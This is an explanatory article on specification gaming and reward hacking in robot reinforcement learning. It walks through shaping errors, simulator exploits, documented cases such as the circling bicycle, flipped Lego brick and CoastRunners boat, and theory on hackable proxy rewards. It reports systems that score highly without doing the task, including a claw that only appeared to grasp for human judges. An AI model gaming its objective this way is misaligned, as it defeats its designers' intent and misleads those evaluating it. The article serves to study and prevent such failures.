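# Specification gaming in robot learning: how a reward function can miss the goal it was written for

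## What is a reward function, and how can it differ from the goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. It is meant to represent what its designers want done, but it can do so incorrectly, and a robot can then score highly without doing the job. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also commonly called reward hacking.

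### A robot arm and two blocks

Suppose a person wants a robot arm at a table to "put the red block on the blue one". The state of the scene at any moment consists of the angles of the arm's joints, how far the gripper is open, and each block's position and orientation. The arm's computer receives only part of this information, through cameras and joint sensors. Many times a second, it sends the motors a command, called an action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the sensor readings into the next action. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task.

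The reward function gives every step of a rollout a number. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total of these numbers, with later ones counting for less:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over everything random, such as where the blocks start. The whole expression is called the expected discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37, so if two policies each earn one point for stacking the blocks, the faster one has the higher return. This basic form of the method doesn't use the person's sentence, so only the rewards determine which ways of behaving count as better.

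A new policy acts almost at random and improves slowly. A million steps of practice is a modest amount, but at twenty steps a second it would take a real arm about fourteen hours, with somebody putting the blocks back after every try. Engineers therefore do most of the training in simulation and copy the finished policy to the hardware, which is called sim-to-real transfer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, and credits the approach with four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and drones that outfly human champions.

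### Four links from wish to motion

Four links connect what a person wants to what a robot arm finally does, and meaning can get lost at each one. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a shorter chain for policymakers, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, including that the mug and the things around it stay intact. The "design specification" is the formula the designer builds in, and the "revealed specification" is what the machine actually does. For a robot that takes its task in words and trains in simulation, the chain has two more stages, the sentence and the simulator.

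A person's description of a task leaves out part of what they want. Someone who asks a robot arm to put the red block on the blue one presumably also wants it to stay there once the gripper opens, and wants the cup at the edge of the table left alone. An arm that stacks the blocks but sweeps the cup to the floor has still done what the person literally asked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use AI models to write rewards, observes that task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave out much of the "how". In an example from its glossary, the intended behaviour is to lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, but the description given to the reward-writing model asks for the cube to be held at a green marker and omits the duration.

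The programmer then has to turn the word "on" into arithmetic, combining positions, distances and contacts into a number that is high when the red block is on the blue one and low otherwise. Rewarding height alone is not enough. In a Lego version of the task, an arm rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside learned to flip the brick over. Rewarding the right final event can also fail. Suppose the arm earns 10 points for releasing the red block on top of the blue one, which ends the attempt, and the programmer adds 0.2 points for every step on which the arm holds the red block above the blue one. Adding reward for partial progress in this way is called reward shaping. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, holding the block in the air forever earns 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 20 points, while letting go earns 10, so the best policy under this reward never puts the block down.

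Even a correct reward shapes a policy only through the situations that occur in training. If the blue block was always on the left half of the table, "place the red block on the blue one" and "place the red block at that height on the left" earned the same reward, so training did not favour the intended rule. If the blue block is then moved to the right, the arm may still lower the red block on the left, where there is nothing beneath it.

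Last comes the move from the simulator to the table. Real surfaces deform, and their friction changes with speed. To save computing time, simulators replace all this with contact at single points, simplified friction or imaginary springs, and a grip that held the red block in simulation may let it slip in the laboratory. The policy may even depend on the error, since, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". They measure the damage as a performance gap:

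G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the expected return of the policy π in each setting. A small gap does not require a perfect simulator, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. It does not show that the robot is doing the right thing either. Both terms use the same reward function, so an arm that hovers for ever with the red block, in simulation and on the table alike, has a performance gap of zero. There is a further complication in that the reward itself may not survive the move. Simulated rewards often draw on exact collision data that no real robot has, and the number an engineer can compute on the hardware is then a different one.

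### What counts as specification gaming

Behavior counts as specification gaming only if it satisfies the written objective and fails to achieve the intended goal. The hovering arm meets both conditions. An arm that drops the red block on the floor does not, because it fails the written objective too. Specification gaming doesn't require any intent to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues point out that finding a loophole is a good sign for someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a high-scoring solution. The loophole becomes a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

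Sources differ on what "specification" covers. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment along with the reward, so they count a policy that exploits a simulator bug as gaming. On their account, the designer made a false assumption about the physics, probably without noticing it. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort their cases by the repair needed. Some need a new reward because the original was flawed, and others need a bug fix or an explicit rule because the environment had too few constraints. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment specify the task jointly. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists simulator bugs apart from reward hacking in its troubleshooting advice, which makes sense for an engineer who has to decide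 what to fix. The broad usage is more useful for judging a robot, because in both cases the recorded reward rises while the blocks stay unstacked.

Some other failures resemble specification gaming. The most common is a reward too sparse to learn from. If the arm earns a point only when the red block rests on the blue one, a nearly random policy may never earn it, and the learning algorithm can't improve the policy because near misses score zero, just like attempts that are far off. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect when this has happened, but it happens so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches nothing. In these cases the reward matches the goal, but the policy fails to earn it. Sparse rewards are still relevant to specification gaming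 because they are the usual reason for shaping, which produced the hovering arm.

In wrong generalisation, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong rule from it, as with the arm that sets the red block down where the blue one used to be. Computing the reward in the new situation distinguishes this from gaming. If the reward is low, the policy has generalised badly, and if it is high but the person is dissatisfied, the reward function is wrong. More varied training helps with bad generalisation, but it cannot repair a reward function that rewards hovering. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends collecting matched comparison cases to improve generalisation by weakening accidental correlations with positions and backgrounds.

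Finally, a robot might interfere with the reward signal itself. Every reward has some physical form, such as a number in a computer's memory or a judgment in a person's head, and a robot could in principle alter it. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. They treat avoiding it as a separate task from writing a good reward, though they also count it among the challenges that specification gaming poses. The difference between tampering with a reward and gaming it as written can be small. Suppose a pressure pad on top of the blue block registers success. An arm that presses the pad with its finger is gaming the reward as written, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a robot that triggers a sensor without doing the task as a standard example of reward hacking. An arm that bypassed the pad and changed the stored score would be tampering with the reward.

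### Reward and fitness

If a reward is only a means of producing behaviour, something else has to say whether the behaviour is any good. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this separation explicit. They distinguished the reward, which drives learning, from a fitness function, which judges the result, and defined the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes this "reward design problem" in a notation it takes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a method for generating reward code:

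R* = argmax E[ F( A(R) ) ]

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function and A is the whole training procedure in a given environment, so A(R) is the policy that training with R produces. F gives that policy a fitness score, E averages the score over chance, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest average. In the blocks example, F could be the share of a hundred test attempts that end with the red block on the blue one, while R might contain terms for approaching, gripping and lifting.

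Using F itself as the reward can be a mistake, as Singh and colleagues showed with a simulated agent on a grid of 36 squares. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and those that depended on hunger alone, as fitness did, performed worse than many that also penalised thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. That difference of 0.04 was enough to make agents go back and forth between food and water. When the reward for quenching thirst was too large, agents did not eat often enough. A good reward function therefore need not resemble the goal, and it also has to suit the learner and its surroundings. The total reward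 a policy collects does not show how good the reward function is, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

But people also write F, using much the same measurements as they use for the reward. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), a paper on robot planning, a cube task counts as a success when the cube is within 0.04 metres of its target position, regardless of the cube's orientation or the gripper's position. A test like this would pass a red block that sat crooked on the blue one, or one that the gripper still held. Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, has a success flag, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts an episode as successful if that flag comes on at any step. Such a rule would count a red block as stacked even if it landed on the blue one and then rolled off. R* is the best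 reward only relative to F, so where F departs from the intended goal, a more thorough search for R* yields a policy that is better at something other than that goal.

### Force, sight and damage

All this applies to any learning machine, but a robot's body adds physical quantities that are easy to leave out of a reward function. Force is the clearest example. A reward based only on positions doesn't measure how hard the arm presses, so a light touch and a crushing one earn the same reward if they end in the same place. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated care task in which a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward at one point pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

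Watching a robot on video doesn't always show whether it has met the goal. As *Physical AI* notes, video can show that an object moved without showing what force moved it, and a camera records from only one side. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a simulated claw, trained on people's judgments of video clips, moved between the camera and the object and only appeared to hold it. Automated judges have the same problem. During the work on *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, scored clips whose camera angles hid the outcome being scored, and people discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves.

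A reward function can also leave out damage. A simulator typically doesn't model wear, heat or metal fatigue, and it restores the arm to its original condition after every attempt. Slamming the red block down doesn't reduce the policy's reward unless someone has added a penalty for it. On a real table, the same motion can crack the block or bend the gripper, and the damage remains for the next attempt.

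## What have robots and simulated bodies done with misspecified rewards?

Reports of robots and simulated bodies gaming their objectives go back to the 1990s, and the same six cases, all in software, appear in most discussions. A bicycle rode in circles instead of heading for its goal. A soccer player vibrated against the ball. An arm flipped a Lego brick that it should have stacked, and another moved a table instead of the block on top of it. A boat circled for points instead of finishing its race, and a population of artificial creatures fell over instead of walking. Reinforcement learning produced the bicycle, brick, boat and table cases. An evolutionary algorithm, which breeds designs over many generations, produced the creatures. The method used for the soccer player is uncertain. Several of the stories have changed in retelling, sometimes in ways that hide what went wrong.

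### Reward for progress, no charge for retreat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because the agent had to do both at once, they used shaping to help it learn. Their first reward function rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They report, in a passage reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Circling also helped it balance, since a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

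The instruction "ride to the goal" was clear enough here, but the designers introduced the error when they turned it into a formula. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes forward and back gains a point each time. With no discounting and no time limit, it can collect more points this way than by reaching the goal. If each step away from the goal loses an extra 3 points, the same loop loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus. Adding this matching penalty is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell showed leaves the best policy unchanged in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

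Ng and colleagues also report a case from soccer. Because possession matters in the game, the designers rewarded the player for touching the ball. The player learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Like the bicycle, it could undo its progress without penalty and then earn the same reward again. The designers wanted a player that used the ball to win, but their formula rewarded every touch.

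This report is brief and second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example. People who retell the story often credit the player to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a team for the simulation league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. But their own account of the team, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), doesn't include the story. They used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, so if the vibrating player was theirs, it may not have come from reinforcement learning.

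Their account also describes a scoring rule that rewarded approaching and kicking the ball without letting either dominate the score. Each kind of success counted for more than all the lesser kinds combined. Getting near the ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point to a player, and kicking it at most a hundredth, so a player that only kicked would soon have stopped gaining points. A goal was worth a full point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Andre and Teller reasoned that once a team could score goals, the small rewards for approaching and kicking would have no appreciable effect on its fitness. Their team finished mid-table, with one win, one loss and one draw.

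### Measures that stood in for the outcome

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward for the finished stack alone was too sparse to teach the arm anything, so they also rewarded stages of the task. At each step, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having grasped it, and 1 for having stacked it. They also tried graded rewards for getting closer. The case is usually described slightly differently, as one in which the arm earned more reward the higher it raised the underside of a red brick.

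The program had no direct measure of a grasp, so it counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the paper describes as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm turned the brick over, which raised that face above 3 centimetres, and collected the grasping reward without picking anything up. Popov and colleagues blamed "the wrong reference point on the brick".

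Krakovna and colleagues helped to spread the other version. They wrote in their article that the arm was rewarded for the height of the bottom face, and added the condition that the arm not be touching the block, which isn't in the paper's list of rewards. A reader asked why the arm hadn't put the block upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for clearing 3 centimetres, so extra height added nothing, and that the article's wording needed correcting. The difference affects how to fix the reward, because a designer who blames a height reward might cap it, and this one was already capped.

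The published figures suggest that stacking would have earned more reward than flipping. An attempt lasted 150 steps, so the grasping reward alone could total at most 37.5. The graded bonus for carrying the brick towards its destination, which reached 0.5 a step, could raise the total only to 75. Policies that stacked reliably scored over 100. If the faulty version gave similar amounts, the arm had learned to earn a smaller reward that was much easier to find.

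Popov and colleagues mention two other failures on the way to a working reward. Some arms gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others didn't stack the brick because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began, which is the hovering arm problem in a real experiment. The project did succeed, though retellings tend to leave this out. The final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The researchers also found that they could avoid shaping altogether, using only the reward for a finished stack, if they started practice attempts at points along the path of an already successful controller. This requires a trained controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

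*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal set of racing games, assuming its score would reflect the race, and used that existing score as the reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

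Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, describes the boat as "collecting powerups". The first of these changes is more misleading because a designer can remove a shaping reward and still have a reward for the real task. In CoastRunners the points were the whole reward, and removing them would have left the agent with nothing to learn from. The score presumably caused less trouble for human players because they already knew they were in a race, knowledge that wasn't part of the score OpenAI used as the reward.

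In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints, so the search could change the body as well as the behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm scores every member of a population, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the process. The fitness function that sets the score serves as the reward function, and nothing else checks the result. Sims scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories that Sims co-authored, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them enough speed that they didn't need to do anything else in ten seconds. Some added a somersault to keep moving.

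In the account by Lehman and colleagues, Sims gave each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in its upright stance was already gone. The score still measured speed, but a creature could no longer gain speed by falling from its starting stance. In some other versions of the story, the creatures fall towards a target and Sims moves the taller ones further back, but the account by Lehman and colleagues has no target.

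A repair of this kind doesn't always work. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work in a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the creatures on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which closed the loophole because a motionless tower could not raise that block. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, which would have looked like a breakthrough in jumping to anyone who saw only the scores. When Krcah looked at the creatures, he found a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung up into the air as it fell.

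Physical robots can also exploit misspecified rewards. In an experiment published in 2004, researchers rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path. It could go forward, left or right, so they expected it to follow the path to the end. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating combinations of these moves, and it went back and forth over the straight first stretch. The robot's sensors were too limited for the researchers to base the reward purely on its position, so they added a reward for choosing the forward action, which is a better but still indirect measure of progress. A simulator would have given them the robot's exact position.

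### Faults in the simulator

In 2018, a user named Chopra filed a bug report about FetchPush, one of a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robot arm is supposed to push a block to a target position on a table, but Chopra's arm got the block there by moving the table underneath it. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward in these tasks is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, within some tolerance, and 0 once it has. Chopra's arm learned by hindsight experience replay, which uses failed attempts by treating wherever the block ended up as if it had been the target.

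Under the default settings, every block position outside the tolerance earns the same −1, so lists of examples are not quite accurate when they describe the faulty objective here as minimising the distance between the block and the target. Either version of the reward depends on the positions of the block and the target but not the table, which the designers evidently expected to stay still. An engineer could fix this by anchoring the table in the simulator or by measuring the block's position relative to the tabletop. If a real table were bolted to the floor, the policy would push without effect and earn −1 at every step.

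Other simulator faults allowed physically impossible movement. Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that calculated motion by the Euler method, which advances the scene in small steps and treats rates of change as constant within each one. This was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures bred for jumping evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air.

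Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler case with soft-bodied robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution favoured bodies of only a few cells, because the long steps meant their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the simulator chose its time step.

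In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for a cable that catches planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A good controller would stop the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Almost at once, the algorithm produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These controllers created forces so large that the best-scoring one would have been among the most dangerous on a real carrier. The forces were too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the program scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

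Unlike the falling creatures, these failures depend on errors in the simulator. In a correct simulator, or in a laboratory, the twitching swimmers would slow down and the braking system would score very poorly on the original objective. A tall tower would still fall over, because its fall obeyed the laws of physics. Better simulation would therefore fix the swimmers and the braking system, but Sims needed a better measure of walking.

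### The published lists as evidence

Most people come across these stories in lists. Krakovna (2018) published the best known, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which by April 2020 had about 60 examples drawn from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 have nothing to do with robots, and one category consists of evolved solutions that were better than anyone expected.

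Such collections are good evidence that specification gaming happens. A single well-documented case would be enough to show that, and the people who ran the experiments reported the bicycle, brick and boat cases themselves. The collections also show that specification gaming doesn't depend on one kind of algorithm. Evolution and reinforcement learning search in very different ways, and both have produced behaviour that scored well without achieving the intended goal.

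The two collections can't show how often specification gaming happens, because people don't write to a mailing list to report reward functions that worked, and neither collection counts the experiments its cases came from. Lehman and colleagues call the gap between intended and actual selection "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners", but this compares it only with other surprises and doesn't give its share of experiments. Failures are underreported too. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the fault and carry on. Popov and colleagues describe several unexpected failures in designing the reward for a single task, which hints at how routine such failures might be, though the paper doesn't say how many versions the team tried.

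The lists also overlap. Krakovna's incorporated older ones, so finding the circling bicycle in three lists doesn't mean it was observed three times. Short entries also leave out details that a designer might need, such as the fixed threshold in the Lego reward. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once one knows it. A reader who sees only the reward and the loophole side by side in a list may well underestimate how hard the loophole was to foresee.

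Few of these cases involve physical robots, but that is weak evidence that hardware is safer. Most training takes place in simulation, so most loopholes will first be found there. To estimate how often reward functions fail, researchers would have to write many of them for known tasks, train a policy on each, and count the failures using a separate measure of success.

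## Why does an almost right reward produce the wrong behaviour?

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not given a matching penalty for riding away. Adding that one missing term would have removed the loop, for a mathematical reason that holds in any task where a designer adds hints to a reward that was already sound. When the reward itself is slightly wrong, there is no comparable fix, and researchers have had to work out when the error does harm and whether better training makes it worse.

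### Hints that cancel out

Ng and colleagues considered a designer who has a base reward R and adds a shaping reward F to speed up learning. They proved that the addition leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. A designer would normally make it higher in states that look closer to success.

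The proof depends on a cancellation. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. As the path gets longer, the first remaining term shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too, which is useful because training seldom finds the exact optimum. If γ equals 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state where rewards stop, and Φ must be zero there.

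Suppose a bicycle starts 50 metres from its goal and rides a loop that takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back. With a reward of +1 for each metre towards the goal and 0 for each metre away, each lap earns 20. Riding straight to the goal earns 50 once, so three laps earn more. Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, the reward is the change in Φ, so the approach from −50 to −30 earns 20 and the retreat to −50 loses 20. The loop earns 0 in total, while the straight ride still earns 50.

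Discounting can make the same potential look faulty, because a bicycle standing still seems to be rewarded for doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, a bicycle stopped 50 metres from the goal receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 at every step. Over an unlimited attempt, the discounted total is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. Riding to the goal and staying there gives exactly the same total, so the two behaviours differ only in their base reward.

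A potential also fixes the reward for the hovering arm, which earned 0.2 points for every step it held the red block above the blue one. Suppose Φ is 5 while the arm holds the block there and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the arm earns 4.95 for moving into position and loses 0.05 for each further step it stays, so if it hovers forever its discounted total is zero. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on humanoid walking, makes the same distinction between direct shaping, which rewards the value of Φ at each step, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is safe for every task, so a designer who uses one has to know something more about the task.

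The theorem doesn't help when the base reward is wrong, because it preserves a bad ranking of policies too. The CoastRunners boat had the game's score as its base reward, and no potential would have made it finish the race. Even a potential that includes the missing concern doesn't help. Suppose a base reward leaves out the cup at the edge of the table, and the designer tries to protect the cup by setting Φ to −100 whenever it is broken. With γ = 0.99, an arm that breaks the cup loses 99 points at once and then gets 1 point back at every later step. After discounting, those later points add up to 99 and cancel the loss, so the designer has to change the base reward to protect the cup.

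The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring, which experience then corrects. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that how useful a potential is depends on the learner's initial estimates and the size of the base rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it more useful.

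### How close a proxy has to be

Usually nobody has a correct base reward. Training then uses a proxy reward, which approximates a true reward that nobody has managed to write down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper that also circulates with "Gaming" as the last word of its title, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return J under one and lowers it under the other:

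J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it can rank a worse plan above a better one. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, although it gives some plans the same score when the owner prefers one of them.

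Small differences in how much the owner values each room can determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and only 1 for the kitchen, while the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at 2.5 combined.

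These examples work only because the robot has eight possible plans. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns larger sets of policies, in environments with finitely many states and actions. It requires the set to contain an open set, which here means that some policy in it can shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, meets this condition. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank the policies identically. Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking, but a proxy that leaves something out normally doesn't.

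The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable for the eight fixed plans, but it becomes hackable when policies can act randomly. Policy A always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point under both rewards. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, so on average it earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from B to A therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

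An almost right reward produces the wrong behaviour because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum. Each term is how often the policy takes an action in a state, with later visits counting for less, multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Two rewards that rank policies differently give these counts different weights, so some small shift in the counts raises one sum and lowers the other. If policies can vary smoothly, one of them makes that shift, but if there are only a few, there may be none that does. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies in which at least two have different counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy, meaning that no switch between policies in the set raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. This proxy isn't equivalent to the true reward and doesn't give all the policies the same return.

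The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random, which are the kinds of policies training tends to produce. Both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to a much smaller set, containing just the best policy under that proxy and a reference policy. This rules out only a wrong ordering of those two policies.

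Robot policies are usually neural networks whose action probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so almost any useful proxy for a robot will be hackable in this sense. A hackable proxy may still do little harm, because the definition counts any loss, however small, and any pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. For example, the best policies under the proxy that ignores the kitchen still clean the attic and the bedroom, which gives the owner at least 2 of the 3 available points. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe enough in practice.

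### Larger networks, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine such proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained policies on them and scored the results with a separate true reward. Two of the environments involve continuous control of a physical process, as controlling a robot's motors does, although neither simulates a robot's body. In one, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the other, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The remaining two are a pandemic simulator, where the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, and the Atari game Riverraid.

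Pan and colleagues sorted the faults in their proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, for example too small a penalty for changing lanes. An ontological error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one, such as commuting time with average speed. Using the height of the Lego brick to stand in for a grasp would be another example. An error of scope means measuring the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

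The experiments varied the policies' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. The largest network was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but they earned less true reward in five of the nine settings: three of the four traffic settings, one of the two pandemic settings and the glucose setting. In all of these except glucose, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

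One of the traffic settings shows such a shift. Cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This kept the many cars on the highway moving quickly, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars got nowhere. Pan and colleagues show the sizes of their effects only in plots, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give numbers for a similar experiment in the same simulator. Their policy trained on average speed had a true reward of −57,380, compared with −2,280 for cars that drove as people do.

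In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low, but the rules were strict when the public could see few signs of infection. In the glucose setting, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that, at $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit, treatment cost more overall. Many people would call that a success, and Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, with patient health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. Whether behaviour in this simulator counts as reward hacking therefore depends on which goal the researchers chose as the true one.

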